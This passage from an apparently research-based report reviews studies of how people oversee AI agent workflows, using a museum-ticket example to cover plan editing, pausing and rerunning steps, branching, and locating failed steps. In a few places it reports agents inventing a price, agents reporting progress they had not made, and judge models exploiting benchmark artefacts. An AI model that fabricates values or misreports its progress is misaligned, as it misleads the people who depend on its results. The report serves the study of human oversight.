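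They did not report which edits did the harm, but the format of the plans suggests that participants may have deleted sub-steps that looked unnecessary but contained details the agent needed. Participants used the delete button 394 times, compared with 183 for adding a step and 126 for splitting one, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. In the alarm plan, the first sub-step was to get the alarm setting information, with the time and days in brackets. A person who deleted that line as obvious would also have deleted "07:30 AM" and "Monday to Friday", which appeared nowhere else in that step.

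The editor had no undo command, and participants asked for one. Shneiderman considered such easy reversal essential to direct manipulation. Participants also could not return to the plan once the run had started, so they could not correct a bad edit that they noticed only when the agent took its first action.

People may edit plans less often in ordinary use than they did in this experiment. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but editing was presented as part of the job and participants earned a small bonus for good plans. Many people leave the plan alone when editing is optional.

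### Questions draw out more than the plan does

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested an optional plan editor on people much closer to the non-programmers this report covers. The 24 participants used spreadsheets regularly and knew formulas, but only a third worked in technology. Each did one task with an Excel agent that acted immediately, and a similar task with a version that first asked questions and then showed a plan of up to seven short steps. They built budgets or schedules, or searched a dataset for a holiday or a film.

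Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and just two edited it directly, although 14 praised the ability to do so. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and on average expressed 4.1 requirements in their replies, compared with only 0.7 after seeing the plan. A question points to something undecided that a finished plan would make seem settled. If a participant left a question unanswered, the agent made an assumption and wrote it into the plan, where the participant could at least see it.

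Planning reduced later rounds of correction from 2.2 to 1.4, but participants took longer overall (10.4 minutes against 8.8). They preferred the planning version on most questions. It moved much of the discussion to before the run, but there is no evidence that it produced better spreadsheets. The finished workbooks had similar features with both versions, and Kumar and colleagues did not score them for correctness.

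The way a plan is displayed also affects how closely people examine it. *Waypoint* (2026) compares a special plan viewer for coding agents with an ordinary plan mode. Participants went through 21 rounds of revision with each, but made 83 interventions with the viewer and 54 without it. Fourteen of the sixteen participants also spent more time when using the viewer. However, they were users of coding agents, so the results may not apply to non-programmers, and more interventions do not establish that the plans improved.

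People may also check plans less carefully over time. In the AMBIPOM study by He and colleagues, 10 of 13 participants preferred to inspect and clean up the plan thoroughly before running it, but they became less rigorous later in the session as they grew to trust the system's AI-assisted editing. Reviews probably have to be short if people are to keep doing them.

### A short procedure for reviewing a plan

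The following procedure is drawn from these findings. None of the studies tested it as a whole.

1. Look for a missing requirement. Go back to the original request and match each part of it to a step. The museum plan needs to cover two adults, both children, four visits and the amount saved. If one step has to do two jobs, like the step with both currency exchanges, give each job its own step.
2. Look for a wrong source. Every step that looks something up should say where. "Find day prices on the museum's own website" is safer than "find day prices".
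3. Look for a missing dependency. Ask what each step needs and which earlier step provides it. The credit-card plan fails this check because nothing provides the full card number.
4. Look for an unstated assumption. Ask what the agent would have to take for granted about the family, such as where they live, and what it should do if it can't find something. The parent could add "if there is no child price, stop and ask me" to the first step.

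A person who finds a faulty step should change only that step, then reread the later steps that depend on it. Before deleting a line that looks redundant, they should check whether it contains a time, an amount or a name that appears nowhere else. If the tool has no undo command, it helps to save a copy of the original plan before editing.

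## Stepping in while the workflow runs

The invented child price of 20 appears only when the first step of the museum workflow runs, and a person watching the run can catch it then. Several research systems let people pause a workflow, correct one step and continue without losing unaffected work. In the study closest to this report's question, people who worked this way understood the agent better and typed less, but their spreadsheets were about as correct as before.

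### Pausing, editing and rerunning

Suppose the museum workflow has finished node 4 when the parent notices the 20 in node 1. The correction then goes as follows.

1. Pause. The system starts no new steps and keeps the outputs it already has. A pause need not stop everything: *AdaLens* (2026) describes a tool with which analysts can pause, change or end a single thread of a long data analysis.
2. Inspect. The parent opens node 1 and reads "adult 40, child 20".
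3. Edit. The parent replaces the 20 with 30. The system has to treat this value as fixed, because an agent that ran node 1 again might fill in 20 again.
4. Mark what is out of date. The system follows the arrows from node 1 to node 3 and from node 3 to node 4, and marks both. No arrow leads from node 1 to node 2, so the pass prices stay valid.
5. Rerun. Node 3 recalculates the cost of four visits as 440. Node 4 subtracts the stored 270 for the passes and gets 170.

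*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (Rosen and Rosen, 2026) gives an exact rule for the fourth stage. Each node has an identity, a short code computed from its instructions, its own inputs and the identities of the nodes whose outputs it uses. If a node's identity hasn't changed, the system reuses the stored output. Otherwise it runs the node again. Correcting node 1 changes its identity, which changes the identity of node 3 and then that of node 4, so all three run again. Node 2's identity doesn't depend on node 1, so the system reuses its stored output.

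A language model may answer differently the second time, so rerunning the whole workflow, though simpler, could replace a correct pass price with a wrong one. Rosen and Rosen tested this risk on a memo about expanding remote medical appointments. They changed some material on staff recruitment that the memo did not depend on, so the memo should have stayed the same. Their graph system left it alone in all three runs. A model given only the old memo and the current sources rewrote the memo every time, and in two of three runs it added the recruitment material. When the researchers also told the model exactly what had changed, it added that material in all three runs.

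The graph system was almost certain to pass this test because it had the dependencies and the model did not. The more useful finding is that a model told what had changed still changed other things. In a second test, the researchers edited the criteria for the recommendation. Every version put the new criteria into the final memo, but only the graph system kept the intermediate documents consistent with the memo. It was also slower, taking 74 seconds while the others took 31 to 39. Both researchers work for a company, ThruWire, and they ran each condition only three times, which is very few.

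Other systems track dependencies less closely. *CausalFlow* (2026), which concerns automatic repair, treats a run as a chain in which every step depends on all the steps before it, so any edit requires rerunning every later step. If the museum agent had looked up the pass prices after the day prices, it would have to look them up again whenever the day prices were corrected. This wastes work, but it cannot leave a later step out of date.

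### Branches and resets

A correction can be a mistake, so many systems keep the original run and continue from the edited step in a second version, or branch. *Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) presents a data-analysis agent that draws its work as a graph and stores the result of every step. When the user comments on any past action, the system restores the graph as it was after that action, makes the change in a new branch and reuses the stored results of unchanged steps.

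In Bai and colleagues' example, an invented analyst called Alice is comparing the average ratings of film genres. She sees that about 20% of the records have no rating and that the agent has dropped them. She tells it to count the missing ratings as 0, and the genres' averages fall by 0.6. This is a poor correction, although they present it as a successful one. It treats unrated films as if someone had rated them zero, and dropping those records was more defensible. Branching lets Alice compare the two versions and go back, but it can't prevent an error like this. The demonstration included no user study.

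AGDebugger applies the same idea to agents that work by sending each other messages. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a tool for developers. Before an agent processes a message, the tool saves a checkpoint of every agent's state. For the web agent, this includes the current page's address and scroll position. When the user rewrites an earlier message, the tool resets the agents to that message's checkpoint and continues in a new session alongside the old one.

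The reset is only approximate because it cannot reverse changes saved on a website's servers or take back an email. Since branching cannot undo actions that affect the outside world, the workflow needs to pause before taking them.

Epperson and colleagues asked eight people, all researchers or graduate students with experience with language models, to correct a failed run in 30 minutes. One of the two tasks was to find the number of at-bats of the 1977 Yankees player with the most walks. They gave participants a list of known errors to save time. Participants made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific, but only two people got the agents to the right answer. Both had edited messages near the beginning of the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading it.

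The researchers had picked tasks on which their agents consistently failed. Newer models would probably do better, but two of the difficulties would remain. Some participants gave the web agent several jobs in one message, and nothing on the screen showed that it was not built to handle this. Others could not tell whether an edit had worked, because the model might have changed its behaviour anyway or might still be following older messages. One resorted to writing instructions in capital letters.

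Participants still rated the reset feature at 4.9 out of 5, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they could fix the run. Overwriting a price in a plan graph should be easier than rewriting a message. Once node 1 contains 30, a node that multiplies the ticket prices can't use the old value of 20, and the parent can check that 400 has become 440.

### When the graph lacks an arrow

This works only if the graph has an arrow for every dependency. For example, a fifth museum node could draft a price list for the grandparents. The graph shows an arrow to it from the pass prices, but its agent also copied the day prices from notes that all the agents share. When the parent corrects the child price, the system reruns nodes 3 and 4 but not the price list. The saving is now based on a ticket price of 30, while the list still shows 20, and the graph marks both as up to date.

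Manivannan (2026) measured how quickly such omissions add up in BoardroomAI, a prototype in which specialist agents debate a business decision and a person can change an assumption partway through. For example, if a company cuts its launch budget from 100 million to 40 million, the system withdraws a plan based on paid advertising but keeps one based on regional partners.

The system decides what to withdraw by following the arrows. It keeps a conclusion with several independent justifications as long as one of them still holds, and it stops following a path when it reaches a node whose status and supporting reasons have not changed. A similar rule would save work in the museum workflow. If a node outputs only whether the passes are worth it, and the answer is "yes" at both 130 and 170, nodes that use only that answer don't need to run again.

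Manivannan tested this on 600 computer-generated graphs. The system found every affected node by inspecting 15% of the nodes, while following every arrow to its end required inspecting 60%. He then deleted arrows at random.

| Arrows deleted | Affected nodes found | Cases with every affected node found |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 96% | 81% |
| 10% | 91% | 60% |
| 20% | 85% | 47% |
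| 30% | 75% | 24% |

When one in ten arrows was missing from the graph, four in ten repairs left something out of date. BoardroomAI is meant to redo the whole discussion when its graph looks unreliable, but Manivannan switched that off for the test. An unreliable graph is hard to notice because a missing arrow leaves no trace on the screen. The test also does not establish how many arrows a language model would omit when drawing a graph for a real task.

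Even a complete graph did not guarantee a usable repair. In a small trial, AI agents worked through 12 invented business cases, each with a change partway through. Selective repair preserved everything it should have, but it produced a valid decision in only six cases. It withheld a decision in the other six because the final step had not received enough of the unchanged constraints and criteria. Redoing the whole discussion produced a valid decision every time. A step that runs again needs its unchanged inputs as well as the new one. Node 4, for example, needs the stored pass prices along with the corrected 440. No people took part in either test, so neither shows whether users would spot an incomplete repair.

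### Pista, a spreadsheet agent that pauses

Stepwise control for non-specialists grew out of tools for data analysis. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues built one interface that stopped at each step to show editable assumptions and the resulting code, and another that let users edit all the assumptions first, then the plan, then the code (*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, 2024). WaitGPT, also from 2024, drew the generated code as a graph. WaitGPT's users could inspect the data between operations and change the operations directly on the graph, according to *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026).

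Sabouri and colleagues applied this approach to spreadsheets with Pista, an agent that works inside Excel. Spreadsheets are a good place to test whether people who cannot read code can supervise an agent, because many of them can read a formula. Pista also responds to the two complaints from the researchers' earlier study, that calculation logic was hidden and that edits had unpredictable effects.

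Before it starts, Pista lists the actions it plans to take and the decisions the user may want to make, such as what to do with missing values. The user can add, remove, reorder or reword these decisions. Pista then reveals its work one step at a time. A step is a change to the data or to a calculation, or a decision that affects what comes later.

At each step, the user sees an explanation of what the agent did and why, along with the formula, the cells it reads from and the cells it fills. If one formula has filled 500 cells, the user checks the formula instead of 500 highlighted values. In the museum example, the user could see here that a formula multiplied the visit cost by three instead of four, but might miss an invented price without looking at the cell that the formula reads.

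Two controls appear next to the explanation. "Ask" lets the user ask questions about the step and suggests some. "Edit" takes a typed instruction that applies only to that step, and suggests possible changes. The user selects the step by clicking but still describes the correction in words, so this is targeted feedback more than direct manipulation.

If an edit changes data or logic that later steps rely on, Pista opens a new branch and generates all the later steps again, including those the edit doesn't affect. A parent who corrected a day price might therefore see the pass prices change too, though the old branch would still hold the originals. Pista saves the state of the spreadsheet after every step and displays the branches as a tree, so the user can click back to an earlier version.

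### What the Pista study measured

Sixteen people aged 21 to 31 did one task with Pista and a similar one with a plain version that changed the spreadsheet at once and then summarised its changes. Twelve were graduate students and the other four worked in financial analytics. The researchers recruited through departments of management, financial analytics and computer science, and did not report how many participants could program. All had used Excel before, and three quarters used language models often or always.

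The two tasks came from questions on Excel forums, and each had five requirements. One involved looking up prices for several products, summarising costs and colour-coding the results. The other involved calculating weighted revenue from two sheets and removing duplicates.

| Average per session | Pista | Plain version | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 | Not reported |
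| Issues detected | 2.12 | 1.75 | Not reported |
| Prompts sent | 3.18 or 2.19 | 4.00 | Yes, for 2.19 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 | Yes |
| Coded segments in explanations | 4.38 | 2.94 | Yes |

Sabouri and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable, but with sixteen participants and widely spread scores, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The count of detected issues includes those the tool flagged as well as those people found, so closer human attention does not fully explain Pista's small advantage.

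The paper gives two averages for the number of prompts, 3.18 and 2.19, and doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure probably counts everything participants typed to correct the agent, while the lower one leaves out edits to single steps. The gap is almost exactly one prompt per person, the researchers' chart separates standard prompts from edits, and they write that people replaced repeated prompting with "a single, targeted edit". If this interpretation is right, the significant result covers only standard prompts. Total prompts fell by less, from 4.00 to 3.18, and the paper reports no test of that drop.

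The reduction in words is clearer. One participant used 40 words to tell the plain version which column to change, where the prices were and which items to count. With Pista, the same person asked it to apply the price formula to orders 1 to 7, because the selected step already supplied the rest.

To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants to explain what the agent had done and why, then counted each mention of a procedure, a mechanism, a formula, an error or a specific cell. Participants explained more after using Pista, while their explanations of the plain version were mostly about errors. This is the best evidence that Pista helped, although Pista had shown them an explanation of every step and some participants may have been repeating it.

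Participants also felt more in control, and twelve of the sixteen felt more ownership of the result. Fifteen used branches, typically three times. Only six used the display of formulas and affected cells, even though participants said that seeing the formulas made checking manageable.

### Whether oversight requires taking part

Sabouri and colleagues argue that meaningful oversight requires "active participation in decisions as they are made" rather than better ways of reviewing finished work. Some of their evidence supports this. One participant noticed a formatting decision that they would not otherwise have thought to check, and others could say exactly where the agent had departed from what they wanted.

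But the study did not compare taking part during the run with good review afterwards. The plain version offered only a summary, whereas Pista added pauses, explanations, formulas, warnings, edits and branches all at once. Five participants said the pre-run list of decisions revealed discrepancies they would have missed, which is a benefit of planning rather than of stepping in. A fair test would give one group Pista and another group the same formulas and explanations after the agent had finished.

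Chen and colleagues came closer to that test with MUSE, an assistant that monitors a data-science agent and summarizes its log at five levels of detail. MUSE marks suspicious steps with a warning. The user can drag a step into the chat to ask about it, or press a button to choose a repair while the agent is still working.

Fifteen people each built two prediction models, for example to forecast food-delivery times. Five used MUSE, five had the agent's raw log, and five had layered summaries with the same kind of warnings as MUSE but could not act on them from within the display. One person in this last group complained about having to wait until the agent finished before giving it new instructions. The two groups with summaries, including the MUSE group, each succeeded in 9 of 10 tasks, compared with 5 of 10 for the group with raw logs. Chen and colleagues counted people as experts if they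 had more than five years of computer-science training or of experience building agents.

| Tasks completed correctly | Raw log | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Novices | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise made no significant difference, but they compared only completion times and numbers of attempts. Experts' and novices' success rates differed widely with raw logs but were nearly equal with either kind of summary. For non-programmers, a readable summary of the run seems to have mattered much more than the ability to change it midway.

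Each cell covers only two or three people, and the tasks and models differed between groups. A result of 9 out of 10 also left MUSE almost no room to do better. MUSE did help people act on what they saw. Its users resolved an average of 2.8 warnings each, compared with 0.8 for users of the plain summaries. They mostly acted on warnings that had an obvious technical fix, and on far fewer that required judging what the data meant, as a parent does with a ticket price.

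In both studies, trust rose without a matching rise in success. MUSE users trusted the results more than users of the plain summaries did, but succeeded at the same rate. Sabouri and colleagues see trust that grows during the work as a basis for calibrated trust, because people could inspect each step before relying on it. One participant trusted Pista more even while checking it by hand, but another "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" because they trusted it more. Nearly half the requirements were unmet, so that person had good reason to keep checking, and checking less can lead to overreliance. The study did not measure whether people trusted the correct steps more than the faulty ones.

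The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Sabouri and colleagues make. Taking part helps people understand what an agent did and correct it in fewer words, but neither study found that it made the result more accurate than a good summary would. Stepping in is easiest to justify before an irreversible action, such as a payment or an email, because a review after the run comes too late. For other actions, its value depends on how well people can find faults after the run and how many interruptions they will tolerate before they start approving steps without reading them.

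## Finding the step that failed

The parent in the museum example can correct the child price in seconds once they know it is the problem. At first they see only a saving of 130 in node 4, which worked correctly, so they have to trace the error back to the step that caused it. Anyone can do this by hand on a small graph, but people need help with a long run, and several research tools make the trace easier to search. Some also try to identify the step that failed, but even good automatic methods pick the exact step in only about half of the failures that agents produce on their own.

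### Why the error shows up somewhere else

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that an early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later. In the museum workflow, nothing about the invented price would have caused an error in nodes 3 or 4.

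In *DeFA* (2026), Deng, Zheng and colleagues look for the "decisive error", the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved the rankings at step 12, another compared them at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The second agent had put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*, although the retrieved table listed *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. Someone who saw only the answer might have blamed the search, even though it had worked.

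Sometimes the last step is the one that failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always choosing the last step was correct for 88% of a small model's failed runs on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. Many of those runs were very short, and 14 of the 34 failed airline runs had only one action. Still, it makes sense to start at the end, because checking the last step takes little effort.

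### Tracing the error back by hand

The parent can find the fault in the museum workflow as follows.

1. Start from the wrong output. Node 4 gives a saving of 130.
2. Check that step's own work. The passes cost 100 + 100 + 70 = 270, and 400 − 270 = 130. The arithmetic is right, so at least one input must be wrong.
3. Follow each arrow back. The pass prices from node 2 match the museum's price list, which clears that branch. The 400 came from node 3.
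4. Do the same there. Node 3 calculated 4 × (40 + 40 + 20) = 400, which is also correct arithmetic. The ticket prices came from node 1.
5. Stop at the first step whose input was right and whose output was wrong. The museum's price list says 30 for a child, and node 1 says 20.

To confirm this, the parent overwrites the 20 with 30 and reruns the later steps. If the saving becomes 170, the error at node 1 was decisive in Deng and colleagues' sense. If the answer is still wrong, there is a second fault, and the parent starts again from the end.

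A step's instructions are also an input. If the planner's instructions for node 1 had been to find only adult prices, node 1 would have followed them correctly, and the error would be in the plan.

A missing arrow can make a correct step appear to have caused an error. In the previous section's example, the only arrow to the grandparents' price list comes from the pass prices, which are correct, so the parent would have to open the list's trace to find where its wrong day price came from.

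A failure sometimes has more than one cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks every step that contributed to a failure. When the researchers could not tell whether to blame an agent's reasoning or an unhelpful search result, they discussed the case until they agreed. A person repairing a workflow can be less strict. If the museum's website is badly organised, the parent will correct node 1 whether the website or the agent is at fault, so they don't need to decide which.

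Users can find the failed step in a long chain faster by checking the middle output first. If the last of 16 steps gives a wrong result, checking the output of step 8 rules out half the chain, and halving the remaining steps in the same way finds the fault in four checks in total. This works only if the error remains visible in every later output.

### Turning the log into a picture

This procedure works only when there are arrows to follow, but much agent software produces only a long text log. For *XAGEN* (2025), Wang, Koh and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at their own company, including seven developers and two domain experts with limited knowledge of AI. One practitioner sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix. Another could not tell whether an error came from an agent or from the ordinary code that processed its output before passing it on. A workflow diagram that shows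 only the agents can also hide errors in that code.

The tool XAgen extracts the agents, tasks and tools from a workflow's log and draws them as a flowchart. The blocks in the flowchart light up in order as the workflow runs, and users can replay past runs. They can also comment on a block's output or change the block's settings.

Eight colleagues with varying experience building AI systems then tried to improve two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up badly. One workflow produced a poorly designed webpage, and the other produced a thin summary of academic research. Each person used XAgen for one task and raw logs with a commercial monitoring dashboard for the other. They rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart best.

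These are only opinions. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone found the right fault or how long it took, and their 2026 version still lists both as future work. They also acknowledge in that version that the design covers only linear workflows, so it would not suit the museum workflow, where two separate searches feed one calculation.

*AgentGUI* (2026), by Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, reports objective measures of speed and accuracy. The tool it describes is for researchers and developers, and displays a run as a feed of actions, a timeline, a set of files and a console. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other. With AgentGUI they took an average of 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Both differences were statistically significant,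 but one participant's score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average. The other seven averaged about 84% with the dashboard, so the typical gain in accuracy is probably smaller than 13 points.

Most of the questions required people to look something up, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. Only two or three per run were about debugging, and participants received guidance on where to look. A better layout evidently helps people read what a step did, but the study provides little evidence on whether it helps them decide which step was wrong.

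### Summaries at several levels

A flowchart of a long run can still contain too much text. *DiLLS* (2026), by Sheng, Lin and colleagues, describes a tool that arranges a run in three levels. The top level lists each plan and its actions, and marks every action as completed, failed or not started. Users can open an action to see its operations, then open an operation to see the log. The tool fills in the upper levels by prompting the agents to report on their own plans and progress.

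Twelve developers who had built multi-agent systems had 20 minutes to diagnose each of two failed runs, one with DiLLS and one with a chronological log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log, and their average confidence was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log. DiLLS was most helpful for spotting bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to see in a log because the evidence is spread over many entries.

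Sheng and colleagues had no answer key, so they can't say how many of the reported failures were real or which one caused the wrong answer. Participants agreed more when they used DiLLS. All three people who examined a run identified 58% of its reported failures with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the log. But people who read the same summary may also make the same mistake. In one run, the agents reported progress when they had only found the same web address again. A participant noticed because she opened the details, which a person who trusts the summary might not do.

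MUSE, the data-science assistant from the previous section, presents each stage in increasing detail: a title, a plain-language summary, a list of sub-steps, details such as files and settings, and the code and raw output. Chen and colleagues compared MUSE with raw logs and layered summaries in a study of 15 participants, nine of whom counted as novices. They came from fields such as education, finance and botany, and the researchers acknowledge that many participants were not professional developers. This makes the study more relevant to non-programmers than the work on XAgen, AgentGUI or DiLLS.

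MUSE users took 17 minutes per task, 35% less than people with raw logs and 9% less than people with layered summaries modelled on DiLLS. Only the difference from raw logs was statistically significant. MUSE users also scrolled less than half as often as people with raw logs (61 times per task against 147), and found it easier to identify suspicious steps than either of the other groups. But Chen and colleagues scored the finished prediction models, not whether people located the faults.

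A botanist with no experience developing agents found the upper levels of the layered summaries helpful but called the operations "too cryptic". This is a serious weakness because a person has to use the details to confirm the cause of a failure.

The faults were also hard for outsiders to judge. In 56% of MUSE's warnings, the agent had made an unverified assumption about how the data was organised or what it meant. An invented child price is a similar fault, because nothing crashes and the result looks normal. Users seldom acted on such warnings, so pointing out a suspicious step was often not enough.

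### Checking the graph with rules

Some faults arise because two steps do not fit together, and software can find these without a language model. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), by Ma, Xue and colleagues, examines ComfyUI, a node editor for generating images and video. The editor refuses to connect an image output to an input that takes a different type of data. But its labels are coarse. For example, they identify a component as a model but omit which family of models it belongs to. A user can therefore combine parts from two families, and the workflow may finish but produce an image with the wrong colours. The researchers found 753 mismatches in user reports, about a third of which had caused no error message.

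Their checker, ComfyTy, works in three stages.

1. Each type of node has a written description of what it accepts and produces, including model families and image sizes.
2. The checker follows the arrows and combines these descriptions into one set of requirements.
3. If the requirements contradict each other, it finds a smallest group that cannot all be true and names the nodes involved.

ComfyTy checks a workflow before it runs, usually in a few thousandths of a second. It caught 66% of 500 faults planted by the researchers and 67% of 108 failures rebuilt from user reports. It raised no false alarms on 765 working workflows, but it caught only 8 of the 20 silent failures among those rebuilt.

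Ten people with at least three months' experience of such workflows then examined 12 workflows, half with ComfyTy's report and half without. In both conditions they saw the graph, the intended result, and the image or error message the workflow had produced. They could inspect the graph but not edit or run it, and they picked the fault and its repair from multiple-choice lists.

| Correct answers | Without report | With report |
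|---|---|---|
| Located the fault | 35% | 87.5% |
| Chose a valid repair | 30% | 62.5% |
| Diagnosed a silent fault | 36.7% | 83.3% |
| Recognised a working workflow | 95% | 100% |

This is the best evidence that a tool can help people locate a fault, because there was a right answer and the gain was large. But even with the report, people located the fault much more often than they chose a valid repair.

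The result applies to experienced users and to faults that a rule can express. In the museum workflow, a rule could catch a node that adds euros to dollars, but not an incorrect ticket price of 20, because 20 is a valid price. Ma and colleagues likewise exclude connections that are compatible but not what the user intended. The checker also misses about a third of faults, so a workflow can have faults even when the checker reports none.

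### How often a model blames the right step

A language model can look for faults that no rule covers. When a task in XAgen finishes, a second model judges the result against the task description, the expected output and any earlier comments from the user. It answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" and gives a reason. XAgen converts these answers to 1, 0 or 0.5 and draws a ring on the node showing the average over several runs.

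The published instructions for this judge do not include the step's input. The judge can detect that a table lacks a column, but it cannot tell whether a step made an error or received one in its input. At node 3, it would receive a request for the cost of four visits and the answer 400, neither of which indicates that a child's ticket costs 30.

Other systems examine the whole trace after a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines two scores for such systems. Step accuracy is the share of failures in which the model identifies the exact faulty step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right agent. Identifying the agent is easier because one agent may act many times. If the same search agent handled nodes 1 and 2 of the museum workflow, identifying that agent would still leave the parent with two nodes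 to check.

Deng and colleagues tested three recent models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs. The table shows the range across the models for each of four search methods.

| How the model searches | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole trace at once | 62–63% | 15–18% | 61–73% |
| Checks one step at a time | 41–47% | 22–27% | 59–61% |
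| Repeatedly halves the trace | 55–64% | 32–38% | 61–65% |
| DeFA | 69–72% | 49–53% | 69–72% |

DeFA, the researchers' own method, resembles tracing by hand. It maps which steps used which information, marks suspicious steps, and follows each one back to its sources and forward to its effects. It then assesses whether correcting the step would have made the run succeed. DeFA helps most with finding the exact step. Reading the whole trace works nearly as well for getting within three steps of it.

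*AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests that some near misses may occur because a model picks the step where the error became visible, while the answer key lists the decision that caused it. So if the blamed step looks sound, the step before it is a good place to look next. Other misses are much wider. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), many of a small model's guesses about Who&When's hand-built systems were more than 30 steps off.

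Accuracy looks much better on a newer collection, Who&When Pro, where DeFA found the exact step in 76 to 80% of 300 runs. *ReCast* (2026) reports that each run in this collection originally succeeded, then failed after the collection's creators planted one error in it. The cause of each failure is therefore certain, but a planted error can be easier to spot than a natural one.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), Xu and Gao used a simple program to demonstrate the problem. The program scored the words in each step separately, so it could not compare a step with earlier ones, yet it found 95 to 100% of the planted errors in runs from two of the collection's agent systems. On one of those systems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56 to 59%.

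Xu and Gao also trained small models as judges, using the answers for that system. The judges scored almost 100%, largely because the agent's written reasoning always stopped after the planted error. When Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, and every newly wrong answer named a step after the real error. A judge can therefore score well on a benchmark and still mistake a later effect of an error for the error itself.

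Failures that agents make on their own are a better guide to ordinary use. In 55 such failures from another collection, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn 54.5% of the time. Together with DeFA's results on Who&When, this suggests that a good judge finds the exact step about half the time. Stronger models already exist and may do better.

### When the judge is wrong

Several XAgen participants valued the judge for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, and some copied its explanations into the agents' instructions. One called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". But thorough feedback can still blame the wrong step, and Wang and colleagues did not check whether the judge was right or whether the copied text helped.

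Suppose a judge wrongly blames node 3 of the museum workflow because "the total leaves out one of the children". The explanation sounds reasonable, so the parent pastes "include both children" into the node's instructions. This breaks a step that was working. Node 3 now adds 20 for the toddler as well, so four visits cost 480 and the saving rises from 130 to 210, when it should be 170. If the parent later finds the real fault and changes the child price to 30, node 3 applies it to both children and the saving rises to 290, even further from the correct figure.

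If a judge correctly identifies the failed step half the time, a person who always edits the step it picks will change the wrong one in about half of all failures. The harm this does is unknown, because none of these user studies deliberately gave people a false verdict. The Plan-Then-Execute experiment gives some reason for concern, because people who edited good plans made them worse.

A judge is safer to use when it supplies evidence that a person can check. *AgentRx* (2026) describes a system that identifies both the failed step and the rule it broke. The parent can then open the flagged node and compare its input with its output before changing anything. At node 3, they would see two adults and one paying child as the input and the correct total for that group as the output. Node 3 therefore did not cause the error, and the parent can follow the incoming arrow back to node 1.

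## Choosing between graph edits, typed feedback and a new plan

After tracing the wrong ticket price to node 1, the parent can edit the node by hand, select it and type what should be different, or ask the model for a new plan. AMBIPOM, the prototype built by He and colleagues, offers all three, along with buttons for merging and splitting steps. Rewriting the whole plan led to the most correct answers in a benchmark, but some AMBIPOM users saw it as a gamble. When the user already knows exactly what to change, editing by hand is safest because the model can't change anything else.

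### What each kind of edit changes

In these rules, P is the current plan, P′ is the revised plan, and S is the part of the plan the user has selected.

- Manual graph edit: P′ = apply(P, edits). The software makes exactly the changes the user specifies, without a language model. The user can add or delete nodes and arrows, reword an instruction, or assign a different agent. The parent could reword node 1 to "find the adult and child prices on the museum's own website, and leave a price blank if it isn't there".
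- Assisted merge or split: edits = planner(S), then P′ = apply(P, edits). The user selects one or more nodes and presses a button. The model works out the edits and the software applies them. The parent could split node 1 into a step that finds the ticket page and a step that reads the prices from it. They could also merge nodes 3 and 4, but then the cost of four visits would no longer appear on the screen as a separate figure to check.
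- Targeted feedback: P′ = planner(S, feedback) ⊕ (P ∖ S). Here P ∖ S means all the steps the user did not select, and ⊕ means joining the two parts together again. The parent selects node 1 and types "use only the museum's website and don't guess". The model rewrites node 1, and the other three nodes stay as they were.
- Full replan: P′ = planner(P, feedback). The parent types the same sentence without selecting anything, and the model writes out the whole plan again. It may also reword node 2, which had nothing wrong with it.

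Targeted feedback can only rewrite steps in ways that keep their inputs and outputs the same, because the rest of the plan depends on them. If the parent selects node 1 and types "find the parking fee too", there is no arrow to carry the fee to node 3, where it belongs, so the parent would have to select both nodes. The model's response is unlikely to mention this, since AMBIPOM gives the model only the selected steps and their connections.

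### The earlier systems, DirectGPT and AIPOM

Targeted feedback on plans builds on earlier tools for editing text and images. *DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface, first released in 2023, that let users select a word, type "synonym" and press enter. The software replaced only that word, so the model could not alter the rest of the text.

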